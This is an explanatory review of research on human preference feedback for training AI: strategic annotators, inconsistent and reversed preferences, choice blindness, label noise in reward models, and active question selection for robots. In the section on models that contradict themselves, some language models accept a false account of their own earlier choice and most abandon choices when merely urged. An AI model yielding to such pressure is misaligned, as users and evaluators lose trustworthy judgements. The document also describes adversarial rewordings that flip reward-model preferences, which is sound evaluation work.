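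Suppose someone accepts an offer of $2 60% of the time in ordinary play and 40% of the time when training an AI. In a reward model with the standard logistic link, the first set of answers makes accepting worth 0.41 more than rejecting, and the second makes it worth 0.41 less. The first estimate is better for predicting what the person will accept, while the second may be better for deciding what an AI should offer, because the person was trying to influence those offers. Without information about which question the person was answering, an algorithm can easily use the estimate for the wrong purpose.

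The change can also outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university, WashU. People again changed their choices to teach an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers later invited them to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier kept up the changed behaviour.

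Treiman and colleagues conclude that rejecting low offers had become a habit. But people might also have come to care more about fairness, or wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. It is hard to separate a change in how people express their values from a change in the values themselves here, because a habit of rejecting low offers that continues when nothing is learning from it affects what a person gets in the same way as a new preference would. Training people in a preference model could have a similar lasting effect, even if it changes only their answers at first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not follow up with their participants.

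Teaching may also change people's values. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* describes an experiment that measured how people responded to unfair offers before and after they learned another person's preferences. The offers in both measurements supposedly came from randomly chosen strangers, so participants' responses could not reflect their view of one particular proposer. The paper concludes that people can learn an aversion to inequality from others, which is a reason for caution about training annotators by showing them somebody else's "correct" answers. The delivery experiments lacked this before-and-after design, although the design still infers values from choices.

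*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments on whether people train AI deliberately or by intuition. An intuitive change in behaviour would come from social norms, and a deliberate one from calculating personal gain. This matters because asking annotators not to act strategically can help only if they are following a strategy.

What people read before they answer also matters. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most did not read the information about how the training would work. Those who agreed without reading it behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. The readers had chosen to read, so they may have cared more about fairness to begin with. In a second experiment, longer explanations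 had about the same effect as short ones. A data set collected with such a notice may therefore mix two kinds of answers. Unless somebody recorded who had read the notice, a model fitted to all the answers would treat the difference as random noise.

### What instructions ask of annotators

Companies that train language models already instruct annotators, but mostly on what makes a reply good. A typical guideline asks them to choose the reply that is more helpful, harmless and honest. This differs from teaching them to judge by partial return or regret, which hardly matters for single replies.

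Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and others, 2025) for the finding that annotators have considerable discretion in interpreting the principles in such guidelines, and that their judgements often differ. Suppose one reply to a medical question is 2 units more helpful and the other is 2 units more harmless. An annotator who gives helpfulness three quarters of the weight sees a difference of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and chooses the helpful reply 73 times in 100. An annotator who gives it one quarter sees a difference of −1 and chooses it 27 times in 100. Both are following the guideline, which doesn't specify how to weigh the two principles.

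A more precise instruction could set the weights and make the answers more alike. But annotators would then be reporting the weights of whoever wrote the instruction, and their agreement would not be evidence that people in general share those weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the variation among annotators and the work of Treiman and colleagues as reasons to treat ratings like survey answers. Survey designers expect the wording of a question to affect the answers, and do not assume that the answers reveal a fixed opinion.

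Whether precise instructions are a good idea therefore depends on whose reward function the model is meant to learn. If a company wants annotators to apply its own standard, they are like the players in the delivery game, who worked with values they had been given. Training can then make their answers more accurate, and it matters little if they would have judged differently for themselves. If the company wants to find out what the annotators or the public want, the same training can remove the information it needs.

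In either case, a team can ask annotators how far they agree with the rule they have been taught, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. If the average were 4.2 out of 7, the team could no longer assume that consistent ratings were sincere, though it would not know what the annotators wanted instead.

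## How inconsistent human preference judgements are

People often contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice, and some may have had no preference to report. This casts doubt on the assumption that people want something definite and only have trouble reporting it, which underlies both better preference models and annotator training.

### Why the same person gives different answers

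In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research and psychology to argue that many answers in RLHF data do not reflect genuine preferences. The first four examples below come from their paper, and the last is the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed.

| Source of inconsistency | Example |
|---|---|
| No opinion | One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions |
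| A preference constructed on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who could have seen it as balanced or as evasive |
| Different readings of the criterion | One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive |
| Inattention | A chatbot merely repeated the user's message, and the same person rated this at 47 and 1 |
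| A real change of mind | Someone sees more outputs and revises what they require |

A single answer can't show how consistent a person's judgements are, so researchers often ask again. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

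A rate of 68% sounds poor, but the standard logistic link predicts that even people with a perfectly stable reward function will contradict themselves. Someone who picks reply A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.4, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The result is therefore equally compatible with stable preferences plus ordinary noise and with a mixture of people who always give the same answer and people who guess.

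Asking the same person again cannot reveal that people interpret a criterion differently, because each person may apply their own interpretation every time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of replies on a five-point scale. When they later rated some pairs again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Annotators were evidently more consistent with themselves about similarity of meaning than they were with each other.

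Rewording instructions can add to such differences, but not always by much. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that agreement among ten annotators was still 0.80, on a comparable scale, under reworded instructions. An earlier study it cites found that paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

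People can also be consistent each time they answer one kind of question and contradict those answers when the question takes another form. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated this with pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

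In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. In one pair, the safe bet paid $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. For every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot. This inconsistency is called preference reversal. Only 29 students ever made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet.

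| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could produce this pattern. They assumed that each person truly prefers one bet, and that choices and prices each come out the wrong way round with some fixed probability. If p is the probability of truly preferring the safe bet, these assumptions imply

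p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The table gives about 0.29, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability. Random error alone therefore cannot explain the reversals.

Their explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough, so they price the long shot too high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chances of winning.

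The reversals persisted in a third experiment, in which 14 students received careful instructions and real payouts. According to an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safe bet all three times. Yet he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating either question alone would have suggested that he had a firm preference, but a reward model fitted to his choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one fitted to his prices.

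It is not obvious which answer he should have changed. The researchers interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after hearing how someone could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly, by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet and buying that back cheaply. Two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

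Reversals were less common in a second experiment, where people said how much they would pay for a bet instead of how much they would sell it for. Collins and James (2015) conclude that a pricing task produces fewer reversals if it matches the choice task better, even if people become no more rational at a deeper level. Answers to two questions may therefore become more consistent only because the questions now share the same bias.

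In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected 1-to-7 ratings of individual chatbot replies and, separately, pairwise comparisons of the same replies. The ratings and comparisons disagreed for 58% of 500 pairs. Annotators might, for instance, rate the denser reply higher but prefer the more accurate one when comparing the two directly.

That figure overstates how often people reverse their preferences, because ties count as a separate answer. If two replies are both rated 5, choosing either as the better one counts as a disagreement. Annotators also agreed with one another on only 63% of comparisons, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between people. But the form of the question affected which system seemed better. When people compared replies, a system trained on comparisons led the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and one trained on ratings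 led it by 5.3. When people rated replies, the leads were 4 and 5 respectively.

### Counting contradictions in existing data

In most preference data sets, no one answers the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two that contain near-repeats: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of items with similar wording or meaning, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's ratings were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within a person's ratings.

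By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included, and a robustness check on 43,933 pairs gives 55%.

Many of these differences are not errors. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained identical replies. The PluriHarms figures come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differ in meaning. One pair consists of a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and a request for a more graphic account of abuse over several days. Someone who rates the second 20 points higher has noticed a real difference, but this counts as an inconsistency under the 15-point rule. The paper's later classification of the answers implies that about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were of this kind.

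The three remaining pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the prompts equivalent. For these pairs, 17% of the differences exceeded 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

The averages show why the kind of inconsistency matters. On a pair of questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48 and 49, so the differences cancelled out. On the reactor pair, 24% did so and the averages were 80 and 65. The second wording made the request seem less harmful to the group as a whole, and adding more annotators would not remove that effect. (Some of them may also have thought that the two requests were not quite the same.)

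Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had rated identical replies from the same model differently. They attributed 25 to having no opinion, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, 4 to confusion or inattention and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. They based these labels on their own judgement of the content. For example, they assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, although the earlier conversation could have affected how welcome it was. Because they selected cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points, the shares do not show how common missing opinions are among all ratings.

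### What a filter removes

A team could leave out its less consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points.

The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent annotators would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

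The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators, where a prompt counts as harmful if most of the panel rate it above the midpoint. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the classification of 17 prompts. Drawing from only the less consistent half changed 11. Prompts flip easily when people are closely divided on them. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will still vote the other way 41% of the time.

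The measure of inconsistency raises a further difficulty, since it does not use repeated questions:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within one harm theme / variance expected for an equally large random set of that person's ratings

One person might rate the harm of four prompts about drugs, from a factual question to a request for a recipe, at 90, 95, 95 and 100, while another rates them at 10, 40, 70 and 100. If their ratings vary equally across the whole data set, the second person will get a much higher inconsistency score, perhaps only because they distinguish mild requests from serious ones. The second person's average is also lower, at 55 against 95. This could partly explain the strong negative correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and average harm ratings, which they interpret as a sign that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness.

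A filter based on this score can therefore exclude people with one view more often than people with another. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a prompt harmful and 40 call it harmless. If the filter excludes 10 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, the share who call it harmless falls from 40% to 17%. Checking the demographics of the remaining annotators might not reveal this, because age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted inconsistency.

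Differences between harm themes accounted for over four times as much of the variance in inconsistency as differences between annotators. It may therefore be more useful to look for topics on which people struggle to answer than to look for bad annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Another way to check a preference is to ask for the reason. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used choice blindness, a method from psychology, to test how reliable such reasons are. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, the next page showed only the selected reply and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply under a heading that said they had selected it.

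Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Some explanations described the reply the participant had rejected. One person had chosen a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, they praised its "specific and accurate information". Other explanations fitted the original choice, which suggests that people remembered something of it without noticing the swap. The rest were too vague to match either reply.

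The detection rate may understate how often people noticed the swaps. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it in the explanation, but nine people who mentioned no swaps there described the manipulation in a later questionnaire. They may have assumed the website had made a mistake, or that it was not their place to complain.

The experiment is stronger evidence against using written explanations to verify preferences than against the preference labels themselves, because people can fluently explain a choice they didn't make. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong. Annotation software records the choice before anyone could swap it, and a person can choose for a good reason and then forget which reply they chose.

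The participants' choices matched the labels in Anthropic's public data set 56.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the data set's creators had agreed with their own annotators 63% of the time. These figures measure disagreement between people, so they cannot show how many participants would have contradicted themselves. Under the standard link, two people with the same reward function would agree about 56% of the time if the replies typically differed in reward by about 0.7.

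### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the same collection, after reversing some of the labels at random. For a small model (86 million parameters), reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected replies. For a larger model (2 billion), it took 32.6%. Accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points for the small model when 10% of labels were reversed.

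The logistic link explains much of this. If people choose A 73% of the time and a share s of their labels is reversed, the data show A winning

(1 − s) × 0.73 + s × 0.27

of the time. With s = 0.3 this is 59%, so the estimated reward difference falls from 1 to 0.37. It falls by half at s = 0.235, but A remains ahead until half of the labels are wrong. Accuracy checks only which reply is ahead, so it is slow to register the loss.

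A smaller difference in rewards is harmless in itself, because comparisons don't fix the scale of the rewards, but it makes the signal easier for other patterns to obscure. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. When Wu used the small model's rewards to pick the best of up to 64 replies, the benefit shrank as more labels were wrong and vanished at 50%. The models trained on corrupted labels still gave the chosen replies higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a team that watched only those scores would have thought the replies were steadily improving.

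It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed the small model's preference in 40% of test comparisons, compared with 23% when the clearest 30% were reversed and 20% when a random 30% were. Wu considers this worrying because people are least sure of close pairs. But the experiment reversed every label on those pairs, whereas people who cannot decide would get about half of them right, so it models a bias shared by annotators better than it models indecision.

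### Models that contradict themselves

Replacing people with language models would not remove the inconsistency. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but some relied on their earlier reasoning to detect the error. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 1.5% of the time with that reasoning in the conversation and 52% of the time without it. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

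A reward model always gives the same text the same score, but rewording a reply can reverse which of two replies it prefers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for such rewordings. Software finds the words in each reply that most affect its reward, and GPT-4o rewrites the text at those points with instructions to keep the meaning. These steps repeat until the reward model prefers the other reply, up to 15 times.

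In a safety data set, the search flipped between 31% and 53% of initially correct preferences, depending on which of four reward models was tested. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model first scored a reply suggesting breathing exercises above one expressing happiness that the user enjoys drinking, but light rewording reversed the order. These rates are a worst case, because the search continues until it finds a weakness, and ordinary rewording would flip far fewer preferences. But the weaknesses still matter for training, because training a language model against the reward model is also a search for wordings that score well.

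The same researchers trained a correction that adjusts the reward based on patterns in the reward model's internal activity. It restored 21% to 65% of the preferences that paraphrasing had flipped in this data set. Retraining annotators would not help here, because the reward model had already learned the right preference but reversed it when the wording changed.

### What averaging can repair

Random error requires the least adaptation from people or models, because collecting more answers reduces it. If a person's true rate of choosing A is 73%, the observed rate will usually fall between 64% and 82% in 100 independent answers, and between 72% and 74% in 10,000. Extra answers from the same tired annotator are less useful, because the errors in them may not be independent.

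Averaging does not shrink a systematic bias, such as the 1.5 units in favour of the longer chatbot reply. Somebody has to identify the bias before they can correct it by changing the preference model or the question. This is harder for the bets, because prices and choices may both be biased and the size of the bias can't be worked out from either. When people interpret a criterion differently, the remedy is a clearer criterion or separate reward models. When they have really changed their minds, the remedy is to give later answers more weight.

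When people have no preference between two replies, neither they nor the reward model can recover one by adapting. If they choose at random, each reply wins half of the time and the estimated difference in reward is 0, which is correct. But people without an opinion may follow any available cue. If they pick the longer reply 82% of the time, the reward model will learn to score it 1.5 units higher. Adding a length term to the model would bring the estimate back to 0, but it would not uncover a preference. Training the same people could get them to choose one reply consistently, but the data would then reflect the trainer's preference.

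## Questions designed to get more consistent answers

Some questions are easier to answer consistently than others. If an algorithm can identify the easier ones, it can ask those. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the wording of a question, but the methods below mostly change which options people compare, what they attend to or how they record their answers.

### Choosing a question by what the answer should reveal

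Suppose a household robot's software considers two reward functions equally likely. Under one the person likes fast movement, and under the other slow movement. It could ask the person to compare speeds of 8 and 2 metres per second, or of 5.1 and 4.9. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose between such questions by their expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

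H is again entropy, in bits. The first term is how hard the answer is for the algorithm to predict. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the reward functions they might have. With invented probabilities, the two questions compare as follows.

| | 8 or 2 m/s | 5.1 or 4.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the faster option if the person likes speed | 0.9 | 0.55 |
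| Chance of choosing it if they like slowness | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Entropy of the answer beforehand | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy once the reward function is known | 0.47 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.007 bits |

Before either question is asked, the algorithm assigns equal probability to its two possible answers. If it chose questions by unpredictability alone, it could not distinguish the useful question from the one whose options the person finds nearly tied. A single answer to the first question changes the odds from even to 9 to 1. To reach those odds with the second question, one answer would have to come up 11 more times than the other, which would take almost 90 repetitions on average.

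An older method, volume removal, has this weakness. It searches for the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most reward functions, and it gives both of these questions the maximum score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a comparison of two identical clips also gets the maximum score, although the answer reveals nothing. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at a different question.

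Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop. If the designer decides that a question is worth asking only when its information gain exceeds 0.05 bits, the algorithm can ask for the comparison of 8 and 2 but not the comparison of 5.1 and 4.9. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the algorithm should stop once no single question is worth asking, because asking several more would not be worthwhile either.

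Even an informative answer may not change what the robot does. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) therefore estimate how much better the robot would act after hearing the answer, and ask only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. Suppose one of two lanes is worth 10 points to a passenger and the other is worth nothing, but the car doesn't know which is which. If it guesses, it earns 5 points on average. If it first gets an answer that is right 90% of the time, it earns 9 on average, so the question is worth 4. If roadworks have closed one of the lanes, the same answer still gives 0.53 bits of information about the passenger's preference, but it is worth nothing because the car has only one lane to take. In a driving simulation, this method scored higher than two alternatives while asking fewer questions.

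### Tests of easy questions with people

Bıyık and colleagues tested their questions on 15 people who judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and on 12 people who judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal. They did not know which method had produced each question.

People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also said significantly less often that they could not tell the options apart. At the end of those two tasks, they compared two new clips, each showing the best behaviour according to one of the learned reward functions. They preferred the clip based on the reward function learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

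That last comparison is the most useful evidence, because it tests what the machine learned from the answers, not just how people felt about answering. But the study only shows an advantage over volume removal, a method that sometimes asks people to compare indistinguishable clips. It did not test randomly chosen questions, and in the simulations the information-gain questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random ones. The researchers also asked people to rank the task's features beforehand to encourage consistency, and never repeated a question to check for it.

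The method depends on the assumed preference model, which predicts that people find a question easy when the options differ greatly in reward. If annotators lean towards long chatbot replies, they may find it easy to choose between a long reply and a short one because of their length, even when the two differ little in reward. The algorithm would then treat a confident answer as strong evidence about what they value.

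### Asking about what the person neglected

People who show a robot how to do a task rarely control every aspect of it equally well. Someone guiding a robot arm with a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from a laptop. More demonstrations could help, but they require more work from someone who has already struggled to give them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shifts some of this work to the robot, which generates pairs of movements for the person to choose between.

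The robot first has to find out what the person neglected. The method for this comes from an earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which assumes that people produce a demonstration with a probability proportional to

exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is a feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, w is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how much attention they paid to it. If they care a great deal about the laptop but paid it no attention, βw is 0, and it is also 0 if they don't care about the laptop at all. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the robot needs further information to tell which is true.

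It can, however, detect that one of the two has occurred. A feature varies less from one demonstration to the next when people control it than when they don't. To judge how much variation suggests a lack of control, the researchers simulated demonstrators who either pursued or ignored each feature. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely, and the observed variation is five times as common among simulated demonstrators who ignored the laptop as among those who didn't. The probability that the person was not controlling the distance to the laptop is then 5/6, or 83%.

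A language model, GPT-5.2, then helps to distinguish features a person neglects from features the person is indifferent to. For each feature, it judges ten times whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary for the task, and the majority judgment is used. For example, distance to a laptop is judged necessary, but distance to an apple is not.

Next, the robot resets its beliefs about the weights w. For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps what it has learned. For neglected features, it discards the estimate and treats all values as equally plausible. For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight near zero, with more confidence the more often the language model voted them irrelevant. Without this reset, the robot would start with a confident but unfounded estimate for the laptop and would need its first questions to correct it.

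Maximising information gain is then enough to select pairs that differ in their distance from the laptop, because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the laptop. The robot can also tell the person that it is uncertain about this distance and ask them to focus on it. If it does, the algorithm treats the answers as depending only on the laptop by setting β to 0 for every other feature.

### How much the targeted questions helped

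Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying a cup of coffee. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two relevant features, which made 20 cases. The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 movements that the learned reward function ranked highest.

Resetting the beliefs raised this score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary information-gain selection. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only suppressed the irrelevant features gained less, so discarding misleading beliefs about the neglected features produced much of the benefit. Aiming questions at the neglected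 features without resetting the beliefs was also less effective.

Telling the simulated person what to focus on was less successful. It made little difference with two neglected features, and with one neglected feature the score rose at first and then fell. A person who looks only at the laptop can show that distance from it matters, but not how much they would let the cup tilt to gain more distance. The model also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, so if the laptop's weight grows to 0.9, no other weight can exceed 0.44.

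Real people benefited more. Twelve participants answered questions about the coffee task under four conditions, with or without the reset and with or without an explanation. In each condition they answered two sets of ten questions, one after demonstrations that neglected the laptop and one after ones that neglected a bystander. The demonstrations were simulated, so everyone started from the same beliefs.

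Both the reset and the explanation improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Relative to the variation in improvement between participants, the gain was 1.4 standard deviations with the reset alone, 1.6 with the explanation alone and 5.8 with both. Explanations also made questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The reset did not affect workload.

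The simulation was a poor test of the explanations because simulated people pay full attention to every feature even without an explanation. Real people have limited attention, so an explanation can help them. The explanation also changes how the algorithm interprets their answers, and the study did not separate these two effects.

Participants did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations (p = 0.231). One participant found it helpful to know what to look at, another liked balancing the features, and a third was unsure how much priority to give the feature in question.

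Merker and colleagues also compared these results with those from 12 other people who had guided a robot arm by hand in the earlier study. Answering questions was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7), but the workload excluding physical demand was about the same (20.1 against 22.7).

The earlier study also shows why it helps to name the feature. Participants gave new demonstrations after no guidance, after watching the robot act on what it had learned, or after an explanation. Only the explanation led to a better reward function on average, and watching the robot was no better than no guidance. Cursor users can correct a miss they see on the screen, but a robot's movement has many features, and an observer may not notice which one is wrong.

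### If the diagnosis is wrong or the person ignores the explanation

In the study with people, the robot always had the correct diagnosis, and participants received the task's four goals in advance. Merker and colleagues tested wrong diagnoses only in simulation. When the method wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the robot discarded good information and started with a worse reward function. It recovered once it had enough answers to replace that information.

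Missing a neglected feature could do more lasting damage. The robot would keep its unfounded belief, and because the belief looks certain, selecting questions by information gain would be unlikely to test it. The relevance filter can fail similarly for people with unusual wishes. If a user wants the arm kept away from a box of sugar, the algorithm would start with a weight near zero for that feature. After an explanation about another feature, the user's answers could not change that weight, because the algorithm would attribute them entirely to the other feature.

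The algorithm also infers the wrong weights if people don't follow the explanation. Suppose a person gives a weight of 1 both to distance from the laptop and to keeping the cup upright. Path A is 1 unit better than path B for the laptop and 2 units worse for the cup. The robot asks them to consider only the laptop, but they consider both, so A scores 1 − 2 = −1 relative to B and they choose it 27% of the time. The algorithm assumes these answers are only about the laptop and infers a weight of −1 for distance from it, as if the person wanted the coffee close to the laptop.

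If they do follow the explanation, they choose A 73 times in 100 and the algorithm correctly infers a weight of 1. An algorithm that wasn't designed to account for the explanation would instead infer a weight of 3, to offset the 2 units lost on the cup. An instruction therefore works only if the person follows it and the algorithm accounts for it.

Showing pairs that differ only in their distance from the laptop would prevent both errors. However, after an explanation the selection rule doesn't take other features into account, so the pairs may also differ in those. The simulated people always followed the instruction. The real participants could ignore it, but their answers still produced better rewards, so most of them probably followed it well enough in this short task.

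### Ratings, comparisons and ties

The form of the answer matters too. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), 90 online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half the workers called each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. Nobody told the workers that the second hundred clips were identical to the first. The table shows how often people repeated their answer, and how often they would have done so if they had chosen answers uniformly at random.

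| Format | Same answer twice | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 78% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the ratings are as consistent as the binary answers if small differences are ignored. This depends on how large a difference is ignored, but even with a margin of 2 points, two ratings are less likely to match by chance than two binary answers. Sessions took about half an hour with either kind of answer. However, ratings drifted more, changing significantly between the two halves for 27 of the 45 people who gave them, compared with 15 of the 45 who gave binary answers.

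Robots trained on the raw ratings did no better than those trained on the binary answers. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote a filter that sorts each person's ratings into a high and a low group and gives more weight to ratings far from the other group. If someone rates everything between 6 and 10, the filter treats a 6 as criticism, whereas a fixed cut-off at 5 would treat it as praise. On a scale from −50 to 14, robots trained on filtered ratings scored 4.2 points higher than those trained on binary answers and 5.1 points higher than those trained on raw ratings.

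The people answered exactly as before, and only the decoder changed. One risk is that the filter always creates two groups, so it would treat a person's less enthusiastic ratings as criticism even if the robot did everything well.

That study had different people use the two formats, whereas *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had the same 15 experts use both. They judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, with five experts judging each painting. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers.

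Comparisons don't set the scale here either, so they don't show whether the best painting deserves a 5 or a 3. Zhao and colleagues used the ratings on which experts agreed most to set the scale, and comparisons to determine the order. Without those ratings, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points instead of 0.16.

People also need a way to report that they see no difference. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" option by assuming that a person notices a difference only above some threshold δ:

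P(A) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) − δ)

P(B) = logistic(r(B) − r(A) − δ)

"About Equal" gets the remaining probability. With δ = 1 and equal rewards, people choose it 46% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 3, they choose A 88% of the time, "About Equal" 10% and B 2%, whereas they would choose B 5% of the time if they had to pick A or B. The option reduced wrong answers from simulated people, who followed this formula exactly, but the researchers did not offer it to their human participants. An option to skip would serve another purpose, since someone who can't judge two clips has not said that they are equally good.

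How researchers use the milder answers matters as much as whether they offer them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 291 of 821 judgements after dropping the 148 "about the same" answers and the less consistent "slightly better" ones. The remaining data may contain fewer mistakes, but they no longer show which replies people find nearly equal.

Repeating questions helps measure this kind of noise, but it takes time that could go to new ones. Methods that choose questions by information gain can account for noise without exact repeats. Bıyık and colleagues extended their method to estimate each person's threshold δ and how noisy their choices are, along with the reward function.

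### When choosing questions did not help

Selecting questions can fail when people do not answer the way the model behind the selection assumes. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways for a neural network to estimate how uncertain its reward function is. They trained each on 60 selected questions and on 60 random ones, in 12 simulated control tasks.

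With simulated answers, of which roughly 5% to 15% were wrong, information gain significantly beat random selection for three of the five methods. For the researchers' own method, the advantage was small and not significant (p = 0.077). Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer was the least effective selection rule overall, as the example with the two speeds suggests.

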